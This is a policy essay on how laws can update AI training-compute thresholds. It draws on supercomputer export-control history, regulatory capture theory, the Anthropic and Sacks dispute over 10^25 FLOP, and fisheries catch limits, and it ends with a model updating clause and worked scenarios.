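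One such forecast, used to justify the January 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS, proved wrong. The government predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that by May only one, Unisys, was doing so. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make them.

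### How far the limit lagged

Whether the limit was late or early depends on which machines count as available. In May 1999, a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit for civilian buyers was then 7,000 MTOPS. It reached 28,000 in August 2000 and passed 70,000 only in January 2001, 20 months after the report.

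Compared with single machines, the limit was raised early. Officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected a 26,000 MTOPS computer to be common by early 2001, and the 190,000 MTOPS limit turned out to be at least a year ahead of the market. The government never settled whether to compare the limit with single machines or with clusters. The State Department thought clusters had made the controls pointless, while a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters didn't match a purpose-built machine's performance.

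A 20-month lag was tolerable for supercomputers. If the target doubles every year, that lag leaves a limit off by a factor of 3.2. The same lag would leave an AI threshold off by a factor of 15 if it was meant to follow the largest training runs, growing 5× a year, and by a factor of 46 if it had to change 10× a year to keep matching the same capability.

### Replacing the unit took ten years

The same Stanford study had concluded in November 1995 that MTOPS was becoming a poor basis for export controls. GAO called the unit outdated and invalid in December 2000. Within the next few months, two other expert reports recommended dropping it. But the 1997 law used MTOPS, and the Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require a change in the statute. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions.

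The government eventually replaced the unit anyway, while the law was still in force, by using the law's own procedure for changing the level. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), MTOPS could overstate a machine's scientific power by a factor of two because it counted simple operations that cheap processors had become very good at. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for weapons work.

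The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary one above 2.5 trillion. The United States proposed the change in April 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The group agreed in December, and the American rule took effect on 24 April 2006. Officials had changed the limit six times between the first warning about the old unit and its replacement.

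Minor numbers went out of date as well. One provision exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a duty to notify Congress about certain exports. Officials "repeatedly overlooked" it, in the bureau's words, and removed it in 2006, when no controlled computer was that slow. The rule that raised the main limit to 190,000 left the old figure of 85,000 in one paragraph, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) corrected it 17 days later. Even copying an agreed number could be slow. Wassenaar adopted 190,000 in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the matching American change a year later.

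Replacing training compute with a capability test, or adding such a test alongside it, would be the AI equivalent of replacing MTOPS. The export history suggests that this will be far harder than changing 10^26 to another number, unless the law already allows it.

### Knowing the number and knowing that it will still fit

Bertuzzi describes the European threshold as an early test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. The two conflict less than they seem to, because a developer needs to predict both next year's threshold and whether the rule will still fit its purpose. A rule that no longer fits is likely to change abruptly.

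The threshold for American computer exports stayed the same between 1996 and 1999, so exporters could be sure of it. But it fitted the market less well each year, and a company planning a product in 1998 couldn't know when the government would change it or by how much. After July 1999 exporters knew roughly when to expect a review but not its result, and the increases for civilian buyers ranged from 1.4-fold to threefold. Exporters had little reason to complain, since every change made their business easier. AI developers facing a threshold that might fall would care much more about the size of each change.

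A schedule published years ahead is reliable only while the rule behind it has support. Exporters could no longer rely on the AI Diffusion rule's schedule once the US government declined to enforce the rule.

Arnold and Bernardo list large or unpredictable changes among the main barriers to updating, because such changes make long-term planning harder. They recommend reviews at known intervals, with set procedures and consistent timelines. Developers then know when the threshold can change, though not what it will be, and frequent reviews keep each change fairly small.

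### The case for rules and the reply to it

The best-known argument for tying officials to a rule comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government that always does what is best at the moment can get worse results than one that follows a fixed rule, even if its officials are well informed and well intentioned.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the sensible choice, and the government pays for the dams. People foresee this, so they build. If the law had ruled out either the dams or the houses, nobody would have built there.

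A compute threshold creates the same temptation. Suppose a law requires two months of safety testing for every model above 10^25 FLOP and lets an official grant relief by raising the threshold. A developer finishes a model just above it without preparing for the tests. The developer has already spent the money, customers are waiting, and the danger is uncertain, so relief may well look reasonable. Other developers see the official grant it and don't prepare either, which makes the next request harder to refuse.

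Officials can also be tempted to tighten a rule after promising not to. An official might promise to exempt models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP for a year so that companies can plan, and then find that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is dangerous. Breaking the promise would be right in that case, but developers would trust the next one less.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules for economic policy to be simple, so that everyone could see when a government departed from them. They also wanted the rules to be hard to change except in an emergency, and suggested that new ones might take effect only after two years. That delay would be far too long for a capability threshold.

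The main objection to a fixed rule is that it fails when the world changes in a way its drafters didn't foresee. In the 1970s, for example, several central banks began to target the growth of the money supply because it had tracked spending and prices closely. New kinds of bank account then changed how people held money, and the link weakened. The Bank of Canada dropped its target in 1982. Training compute is a similar proxy, and reinforcement learning, distillation and better data have all changed its link to capability.

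A more elaborate rule, such as a formula that divides by an efficiency index, answers part of this objection. It can adjust to faster or slower progress because its drafters knew that the rate might vary, but not if the index stops measuring what matters, as MTOPS did when people learned to link cheap computers together.

Kydland and Prescott's argument for commitment is strongest when officials know the right policy but are tempted to abandon it. With compute thresholds, temptation is probably a smaller problem than uncertainty, since nobody knows within a factor of ten how fast efficiency will improve. The argument is therefore more convincing for the timing of changes than for the numbers. Officials can promise when they will announce a new threshold and how much notice developers will get without knowing what the threshold should be.

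### A training run planned a year ahead

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer is planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, to start in September 2027 and finish that December. The law has a trigger of 10^26 FLOP and is meant to cover any model as capable as one trained with that much compute today. At Ho's central rate, reaching that capability will take only 10^25 FLOP by the time the run ends. The developer's model would then be capable enough that the law is meant to cover it, but its training compute would still be below the trigger.

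| How the law sets the number | What the developer knows now | Threshold for this run | Is the run covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the statute | The number | 10^26 | No |
| Schedule that divides it by ten each year | The number | 10^25 | Yes |
| An official can change it at any time | Almost nothing | Perhaps 2 × 10^24 to 10^26 | Unknown until the run ends |
| An official announces it each June and December for runs that start three to nine months later | The date of the announcement | Announced in June 2027 | Known three months before the start |

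Under the fixed number, the developer knows exactly what its legal duties are, but its model will be as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP today. If the model causes harm, the government will probably respond with an emergency measure that nobody could have planned for.

Under the schedule, the developer knows a year ahead that it must test the model and can budget for it. But the schedule could be wrong. If efficiency improves only twofold, the right threshold is 5 × 10^25 and the testing was unnecessary. If it improves fiftyfold, the right threshold is 2 × 10^24, and the law misses every dangerous model between that and 10^25.

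Unlimited discretion could in principle produce the most accurate threshold, but the developer might learn it only after paying for the training run. It is also the most exposed to Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem, because the official decides after the model is finished.

The half-yearly announcement is a reasonable compromise for a trigger, provided that the official sets the threshold for the period it will cover. By June 2027 the capability in question will take about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold set at that figure would narrowly miss the run. The announcement covers runs that start between September and February, so the official should estimate the figure for the middle of that period, which is 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has three months to prepare its tests or change its plans.

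Three months is not enough notice for a cap, because a developer that has already bought chips and built a data centre can't easily switch to something else. But if a government promises not to lower a cap for longer, the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling in the meantime. At the central rate, it falls by about a sixth each month and to a tenth of its original level over a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, a cap that can't change for a year must therefore start below 10^24, or below 2 × 10^23 at the top of Ho's range.

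## Who tries to influence the number, and what limits capture

Developers that need long notice of a new threshold also have good reason to influence where it is set. Economists have studied such influence, which they call capture, for half a century, and their theory helps predict who will push for which number. The best measurements of it come from fisheries, where scientists recommend a catch limit each year and politicians then set the actual one.

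### The theory and its critics

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want. The argument has three premises:

1. The state can do things for an industry that companies can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors.
2. Companies and politicians follow their own interests. Companies want profits, and politicians want votes and money.
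3. A benefit shared by a few companies gives each of them a strong reason to organise. The cost falls on millions of people, who each lose too little to fight it or even notice.

One of Stigler's tests concerned legal limits on truck weight, which are much like compute thresholds. In the early 1930s these limits varied widely between US states. They tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed directly with trucks.

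Regulation is usually a compromise, because an official who wants support will give something to each organised group. Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) made this argument, correcting the idea that one industry wins everything. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), made the more basic objection that researchers often infer capture just because a company gained, when a rule can help both the company and the public. Carpenter and Moss say that showing capture requires an account of what the public interest requires, evidence that the rule moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intended and caused the shift.

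Stigler's premises only partly fit compute thresholds. A threshold keeps out competitors only if the duties above it are expensive, and having to send a two-page notice wouldn't keep anyone out. The third premise fits better, since few companies train models near the threshold and each can afford lawyers. But safety groups are also small and organised, so the companies have opponents. Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture is hard to meet when a law states no target.

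### Who gains from a higher line, a lower one or delay

The table covers a trigger for testing and reporting duties. "Delay" means that the number stays where it is although evidence suggests changing it.

| Group | Gain from a higher line | Gain from a lower line | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Duties on fewer of their models | Rivals pay the same costs | Helps those with efficient methods, whose new models can stay below the line |
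| Followers | They stay exempt for longer | Little | Hurts them if their training runs are growing |
| Open-weight developers | No duties that are hard to meet after publishing a model | Little | The same as for followers |
| Safety groups | Officials can concentrate on fewer models | More dangerous models covered | Usually bad, because efficient models escape |
| Governments backing national firms | Relief, if their firms are followers | Duties on foreign leaders, if their own firms stay below the line | Time for their firms to catch up |

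Leading developers have reasons to want either a higher or a lower threshold, and they haven't agreed on one. OpenAI's federal framework would write the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). All three states use 10^26 operations, so the plan would presumably keep that number, while Anthropic wants 10^25.

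Open-weight developers have the simplest position, because a company that publishes its model's weights can't withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. A duty to do either is therefore much harder for them to meet than for a closed developer. France and Germany, whose firms are mostly followers, have pushed for a higher European threshold, as expected from the table.

Some people who favor narrow rules also support updating the threshold. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the narrow scope of a 10^26 threshold but expects the law to need repeated updates as algorithms improve.

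### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It also argued that without a law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A company that already pays for such programmes benefits if its rivals are required to pay for them too.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and said it was to blame for state laws that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

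Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed a compute threshold of 10^25, along with size tests of $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. An agency would review all these criteria at least once a year.

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed the news of Anthropic's draft bill. The next day, David Sacks replied in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that 10²⁵ was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ used for leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more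 easily than small firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Anthropic answered that the lower threshold would cover more of its own models than of most rivals' models. Its best evidence is Sam McCandlish's post about the training compute of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer much of a barrier by itself. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations per second. If training reaches 40% of that speed and a chip rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million. If chips improve at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the same run would cost about $6 million in two years, an amount many start-ups can raise.

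The size tests therefore provide most of the protection for small firms. If the duties cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would lose half of it, but the tests exempt that start-up. The smallest company covered through its revenue would pay 1% of it, and a company with $50 billion would pay 0.01%. The smaller company's burden is still a hundred times heavier as a share of revenue, but 1% is unlikely to put it out of business. The Next Web also read the tests as covering only a few developers. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the October draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language.

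Sacks's word "eventually" is more plausible, because the framework adjusts the $500 million revenue test only for inflation. AI revenue is growing much faster than prices, so more companies will pass the test each year. Companies that build on open models could be among the first. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July he gave the example of Cursor, a coding start-up that had further trained Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. By the usual rule of thumb, Kimi K2.5's 32 billion active parameters and roughly 30 trillion training tokens come to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the law counts the original training, another 4 × 10^24 FLOP would bring Cursor's version to the 10^25 threshold. Cursor's maker passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in late 2025, so it would meet the revenue test as well. The framework doesn't say how to count a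 model that someone else trained first, so Congress would have to decide.

His comparison with 10^27 is weaker. The largest publicly known run used about half that amount, and a larger secret run may well have reached it. But if the law is about what models can do, 10^25 should be compared with the compute used to train the most capable models, not with the largest runs. McCandlish's post shows that such models can take less than 10^26, which is less than ten times 10^25.

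Anthropic's reply is good evidence that the company didn't choose a line to exempt itself, since a 10^26 law would leave out most of its recent models. But it doesn't address the accusation that the proposal hurts competition, because the number of models covered isn't a good measure of how much a law burdens each company. Suppose Anthropic has one model at 2 × 10^26 and five between 10^25 and 10^26, and a large follower has one model at 2 × 10^25. Lowering the line to 10^25 adds five Anthropic models and only one of the follower's, but Anthropic already had a safety framework and staff to run it, while the follower has to set up both for the first time. To judge the effect on competition, Congress needs a list of the companies that pass the size tests and whose largest model lies between the two lines. Neither the framework nor the press accounts of Sacks's objections contain such a list.

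Sacks also has a financial interest, since his firm, Craft Ventures, invests in start-ups. Gizmodo reports that he and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings, but also that in July 2025 Craft invested in Vultron, a start-up making AI tools for federal contractors. Whether 10^25 is a good number doesn't depend on either man's employer or investments. On the evidence so far, it is the better starting point, as long as the size tests stay in the law and somebody keeps them up to date.

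Safety advocates distrusted the draft for a different reason. In June, Anthropic had suggested licensing the outside evaluators who check developers' work, rating them, and assigning the best ones at random. The October draft let evaluators certify themselves, and Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicting that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the company put its business interests first when it made dangerous models hard to block. A low threshold with lenient audits could suit a large developer, so a legislator looking for capture should read the developers' duties as closely as the threshold.

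### How influence enters each route

Lobbying over a formula happens mostly once, when legislators choose the index and its rate. The Reason Foundation cites a historical doubling time of 16 months for algorithmic efficiency, which is about 1.7× a year. A formula using that rate would lower a 10^26 capability threshold to 3.5 × 10^25 after two years, while Ho's best guess of 10× a year would lower it to 10^24. A company that prefers a high threshold can recommend the older estimate, which has respectable research behind it, and then has no need to lobby again while the formula lasts.

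An agency is open to influence every time it consults. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied comments on 40 rules from four US federal agencies. More than half came from business, and the agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business wanted, more so when business supplied a larger share of the comments. Most of those rules covered labour and transport, where agencies could find independent experts. On compute, an agency with few technical staff may have to ask developers to explain the data as well as supply it. In the EU, consulting national experts also gives each government a direct way to speak for its own firms.

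Appointments to an expert body matter most at first, but the data it receives matter more later. Even a panel with no conflicted members can reach a biased result if companies choose what to disclose. Anthropic published McCandlish's post, which helped its case for 10^25, during an argument about that number. A rival that wanted to keep 10^26 would have had no reason to release similar figures. The post is still valuable evidence, but a panel that relies on voluntary disclosure will hear mainly from companies whose figures support their position.

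In a legislature, a company can supply the text of a bill. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic's draft will become a template or the starting point for negotiations. Opponents can also remove a power to update the threshold before the law passes, as happened to the California Attorney General's power in SB 53. This influence is fairly visible because bills and amendments are public, but inaction is less visible because nobody has to explain why a legislature has not changed a number.

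### What ministers did with scientists' fishing limits

Fisheries offer a rare chance to measure political influence on a number, because the scientific advice and the legal limits are both public and can be compared. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises on how much of each fish stock can safely be caught in the north-east Atlantic. EU fisheries ministers then set the legal limits.

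In *Fisheries mismanagement* (2011), Bethan O'Leary and colleagues found that ministers set catch limits above the scientific advice in 68% of decisions from 1987 to 2011. In *Landing the blame* (2016), Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that about seven in ten limits set from 2001 to 2015 exceeded the advice, and that the average excess was 20%.

The excess shrank from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015. A 2013 EU reform set a legal goal of fishing every stock sustainably by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest. That probably helped, but it came too late to explain most of the fall. Some stocks had also recovered, so the advice called for fewer painful cuts and ministers had less reason to exceed it.

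Governments have also tried agreeing on a rule in advance. In 2002, Norway and Russia, which share the cod of the Barents Sea, adopted a rule that calculated each year's catch limit from the size of the stock and normally kept annual changes within 10%. They first used it for the 2004 limit. The table gives the advice and the limits in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Scientific advice | Limit set | Limit ÷ advice |
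|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 110 | 390 | 3.5 |
| 2001 | 263 | 395 | 1.5 |
| 2002 | 181 | 395 | 2.2 |
| 2003 | 305 | 395 | 1.3 |
| 2004 (rule in use) | 398 | 486 | 1.2 |
| 2005 | 485 | 485 | 1.0 |
| 2006 | 471 | 471 | 1.0 |
| 2007 | 309 | 424 | 1.4 |

The gap clearly narrowed, but partly by definition. Once ICES had judged the rule safe, it normally based its advice on the rule, so the advice and the limit came from the same calculation. In 2007 ICES advised a lower figure because of illegal catches, and the gap opened again. Evidence from one stock also can't prove that such rules work in general.

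The EU's experience with cod is less encouraging. A 2008 plan required a 20% cut in the North Sea catch limit for 2013. In December 2012 ministers amended the plan so they could avoid the automatic cut, and they kept the limit roughly where it was. The European Parliament and the Commission sued because ministers had left Parliament out of the decision. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the amendment in December 2015, three years after ministers had used it.

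Following the number didn't guarantee that a policy would work either. Sarah Kraak and colleagues, in *Lessons for fisheries management from the EU cod recovery plan* (2013), found that the plan had failed to reduce fishing as intended. One reason was that the limits covered only fish brought ashore, so crews could catch more and throw the excess back dead.

### What carries over to compute

The fisheries system's most useful feature is that it makes the politicians' adjustment visible. If experts recommended a trigger of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a minister set 10^26, anyone could see the fivefold gap and ask why. Under most AI laws nobody publishes a recommended number, so a threshold could shift far in a company's favour without leaving a record.

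The cod plan shows that politicians who can amend a formula alone may do so the first time it hurts a domestic industry. An AI formula will face the same pressure when it first brings a popular national company under the law. Legislators can make such amendments harder by requiring another institution's consent, though the court case shows that even a successful challenge may take years. The discarded cod resemble the computation that a compute threshold doesn't count, as in distillation.

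The comparison with fisheries fails in four respects, all of which make capture harder to detect with compute. Fishing fleets nearly always want higher limits, at least in the short run, whereas AI companies disagree about the direction. Scientists can survey fish from their own research ships, but they can't count the operations in a private data centre from outside. ICES works towards a fairly clear target, the largest catch that a stock can sustain, and compute thresholds have no equally clear one. Finally, a collapsing stock shows up in the next surveys, while a threshold that is too high may cause no visible harm for years and then a great deal at once. The fisheries record therefore probably understates the problem.

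### How well the remedies work

Publishing the advice and the reasons for departing from it is easy under every route, and gives courts something to examine. But publishing the advice did little on its own in European fisheries, where ministers set catch limits above the published advice for decades. Ministers negotiated in private, and in 2020 the European Ombudsman criticised the Council for withholding documents about national positions until after the decision. A useful duty to publish would cover the proposals that governments and companies submit, and would apply before the decision.

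Conflict-of-interest rules limit direct payment for a favourable threshold. A threshold panel could adopt the good rules that Anthropic's framework lists for outside evaluators, including disclosure of shareholdings, cooling-off periods before they change jobs, and pooled industry funding so that no evaluator depends on one client. Few people understand large training runs, so it would be sensible to let company employees give evidence to the panel but not vote. Conflict-of-interest rules can't do much about subtler influence, such as a member who hopes for an industry job five years later or who has heard only the industry's view of the science.

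Independent data would probably help more than anything else on the list, because every route depends on the figures. Arnold and Bernardo recommend giving whoever updates a threshold the information and expertise to do it. For compute, officials would need the power to demand figures from all large developers for the same date, including those just below the threshold, and to penalise false answers. They could then compare the figures with cloud companies' records. That comparison would not work for a developer such as Google, which trains on its own chips in its own data centres, so officials would need its internal logs or records of its power use.

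Spending is easier to verify than compute, since companies keep accounts that auditors examine. Companies also have less reason to understate it, because they mostly want investors to see large research budgets. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate developers according to their yearly spending on AI research or computing instead of the properties of each model. A spending test also reduces the incentive to lobby over the compute threshold, because start-ups stay exempt wherever it is set. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft in Congress added a revenue test even for ordinary "frontier developers", which the state laws don't have. The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous but cheaply trained model is exempt.

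Limiting the direction in which a number can be moved works well when most of the pressure comes from one side. Under American fisheries law, regional councils, many of whose members come from the fishing industry, set the yearly catch, but since a 2006 reform they may not set it above their scientific committee's recommendation. The share of assessed US stocks suffering overfishing fell from about one in six in 2007 to fewer than one in ten by 2013, though the reform also made catch limits compulsory, which may explain much of the improvement.

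A compute cap could use the same design, since most of the pressure from companies would be to raise it. Ministers could set the cap below the experts' figure but not above it. With a trigger, companies push both ways. The FRONTIER Act allows officials only to raise the thresholds. This protects companies behind the leaders from an official who would lower the line to please the leaders, but it doesn't stop companies that want a higher one. Limiting the size of each change in both directions would be more even-handed. If no single change could exceed a factor of three, a captured official could do only limited damage before the next review. Two such changes a year would allow a ninefold correction, just short of Ho's central estimate for a year's progress in efficiency.

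## Drafting an updating clause that combines the routes

An updating clause can include several terms besides a limit on the size of each change. Arnold and Bernardo give the most practical advice on these other terms in their April 2025 comments for the Institute for Law & AI. They call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and expect bills to omit it unless somebody champions it. They identify three obstacles and suggest tools to address each.

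| Obstacle | What people fear | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Large or sudden changes that upset companies' plans | Reviews at known intervals, set procedures, notice and a chance to comment |
| Overreach | An agency extends the law to things legislators never had in mind, such as ordinary chatbots | A purpose clause, and a list of the data and criteria the agency must consider |
| Weak capacity | The agency lacks the staff or knowledge to choose a good number | A competent updater with access to experts, and enough staff to act between reviews |

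They are wrong that an inflation adjustment was the only updating mechanism in the final SB 1047, since the bill let a state agency choose the compute figures from 2027. A bigger gap is that none of their tools determines what happens if the body responsible for updating a threshold does nothing. The US Commerce Department and the European Commission both received the power to change a threshold, and neither has used it.

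Regular reviews help somewhat. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US federal agencies, which were more likely to review a rule when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". All of them said reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time. But those are agencies' opinions of their own work, and a review can end without a decision.

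### The choices in order

The clause should begin with a single measurable target, so that courts and outsiders can check the threshold. A broad purpose such as public safety would let the updater respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but legislators can put their other aims in separate provisions. For example, Arnold and Bernardo suggest telling the regulator to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no material risk. That instruction would work better as a separate exemption, because in an updating clause it would be a reason to raise the threshold even when dangerous models are taking less compute to train.

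An updating clause can draw its data from public estimates, which outsiders can check, or from confidential reports, which are more accurate. A clause that requires reports must also name a counting method or someone to write one, because the industry has no standard way to measure training compute. Drafters can easily neglect measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology, for example, found that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal specified the override of state laws in far more detail than its measurement methods or threshold definitions.

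The default formula can be a list of dated thresholds or an index. Anyone can apply a dated list, but its numbers may turn out to be badly wrong. An index could fix the threshold in effective compute, for instance 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency. Effective compute is hard to calculate, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that such an index would ignore changes in risk, such as those from better defences. For now, a dated list that an official can override is safer.

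The override provision needs to specify who can change the scheduled number and what they must find first. Requiring clear evidence that the number is wrong makes it harder for officials to change it to please a company, but that evidence may arrive only after an accident. Officials can act earlier if they need only conclude that another number would serve the target better. A drafter can use this easier standard for lowering a trigger and the stricter one for raising it, because needless testing costs a company money, while an untested dangerous model could kill people.

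The largest permitted change to the threshold should be bigger than the target's usual movement between reviews. If the target falls tenfold a year and reviews come every six months, it falls by a factor of about 3.2 between reviews. If officials could only halve the threshold at each review, it would be about six times too high after two years (100 ÷ 16), even if they made the largest cut every time.

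For a cap, it makes sense to let the updater only lower the threshold and to leave any increase to the legislature. The updater should be able to raise or lower a trigger.

Longer notice gives developers more time to plan but keeps an outdated threshold in force for longer. The clause can require three months' notice for lowering the threshold and none for raising it, since raising it only removes duties.

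Exempting training runs that have already begun protects developers from changes they couldn't plan for, but it also gives them a reason to start a run early and keep it going. The alternative is to apply the new threshold to duties that fall due after it takes effect, whenever the run began. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, takes this approach. This is fair for duties that arise at release, such as publishing a report. It would be harsh for a requirement to get permission before training, because developers who had already started a run could not go back and ask first.

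An emergency route can change the threshold for everyone or apply to a single model. Changing the threshold is fairer to competitors but affects many harmless models. In the United States, Congress could authorise interim final rules, which take effect at once, with agencies taking public comments afterwards. It could also authorise direct final rules, but agencies normally withdraw those if anyone files a serious objection, and some developer will nearly always object to a lower threshold.

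If nobody acts, the threshold can stay where it is or follow the default adjustment. Leaving it in place is predictable and preserves the legislature's original choice, but it rewards anyone who can delay a decision. The default adjustment is clearly better when the appropriate threshold changes quickly.

An expiry date forces legislators to review the clause, but they may be busy with something else when the date arrives. If the whole law lapses, dangerous models go untested, and if only the updating power lapses, the threshold stays fixed. Automatic renewal with a compulsory report, similar to the EU's arrangement, avoids both outcomes, though legislators may never read the report.

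### Three ways to divide the decision

Legislators can combine a formula, an agency and an expert body in several ways. The three combinations here differ most in what happens when someone fails to act.

| Combination | If nobody acts | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula applies unless an agency overrides it | The number keeps moving | Fast, and developers can plan around the default | A bad formula does harm until the agency steps in |
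| An agency chooses a number within a range set by statute | The number stays the same | Legislators know the furthest it can go | The right number may be outside the range |
| An expert recommendation takes effect unless the legislature rejects it | It takes effect, if the experts have made one | Rejecting the experts requires an open vote | The experts make political choices, and may have no legal power to bind anyone |

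It is hard to choose how wide a range should be. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 and is meant to keep matching the same level of capability. Ho's range for algorithmic efficiency gains runs from 2× to 50× a year, so the right threshold after two years could be as high as 2.5 × 10^25 or as low as 4 × 10^22. A range that includes both numbers barely limits the agency, but a much narrower one could exclude the right threshold. The FRONTIER Act's range has a minimum of 10^26 and no maximum, so it excludes both. A range is still useful as an outer limit against overreach, but legislators shouldn't expect it to do much more.

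The United States has used the third combination to close military bases. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of bases, which the president had to accept or reject as a whole. An accepted list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it within 45 days. Congress didn't reject any of the four lists produced between 1991 and 2005. Members wanted to save their local bases, but few were willing to reject the whole list to do it. A compute panel could use the same procedure, and requiring the president's approval would help with the constitutional limits on giving outside experts binding power. Congress would find it difficult to reject the panel's decisions, since a resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

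Some American bills would instead make legislators approve every change. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to its 10^26 definition at least every two years. Under a later bill, a new definition proposed by the Energy Secretary would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congressional approval gives a new number more legitimacy, but both designs leave 10^26 in place whenever Congress is busy or divided.

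For a trigger, the formula with an override is the best starting point because only it, of the three, keeps adjusting the threshold if no official acts. Adding an outer range has little downside.

### A model clause and three invented years

The clause below uses that combination. It assumes a law that imposes testing and reporting requirements only on companies above a size threshold like the one in Anthropic's framework.

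1. This law is meant to cover models that could give serious help with a weapon of mass destruction. The threshold should be about a tenth of the training compute that such a model needs with the best known methods.
2. The threshold starts at 10^26 operations on 1 January of the first year. Every 1 July and 1 January after that, it moves one step down this scale: 10^26, 3 × 10^25, 10^25, 3 × 10^24, and so on.
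3. The Agency may instead leave the threshold where it is, move it up one step or move it down two, if it finds that this would serve paragraph 1 better. It must publish its decision and reasons three months ahead.
4. The threshold may not go below 10^23 or above 10^27. A new threshold applies to training runs that begin after it takes effect.
5. If a model below the threshold proves to have the ability in paragraph 1, the Agency may at once lower the threshold by up to three steps for 180 days. The lower threshold also applies to models that a developer has already trained but not yet released.
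6. If the Agency makes no decision, paragraph 2 applies.

The steps of roughly threefold match Ho's central estimate of tenfold a year. Suppose that when the law takes effect, a model needs 10^27 operations to reach the dangerous ability. In the first year, efficiency improves at the central rate. In July of the second year, someone publishes a method of refining finished models that has the same effect as a 30-fold increase in training compute, the top of the 5- to 30-fold range that *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives for existing methods. The Agency responds on 1 September. In the third year it does nothing, perhaps because the government has left its top post vacant.

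| Period | Compute the ability needs by the end | Threshold | Does the law cover a large company's model with the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, January to June | 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |
| Year 1, July to December | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Year 2, January to June | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes |
| Year 2, July and August | 7 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 | Not always |
| Year 2, September to December | 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 (emergency) | Yes |
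| Year 3, January and February | 2 × 10^23 | 10^23 (emergency) | Yes |
| Year 3, March to June | 10^23 | 10^24 | Not always |
| Year 3, July to December | 3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^23 | Not always |

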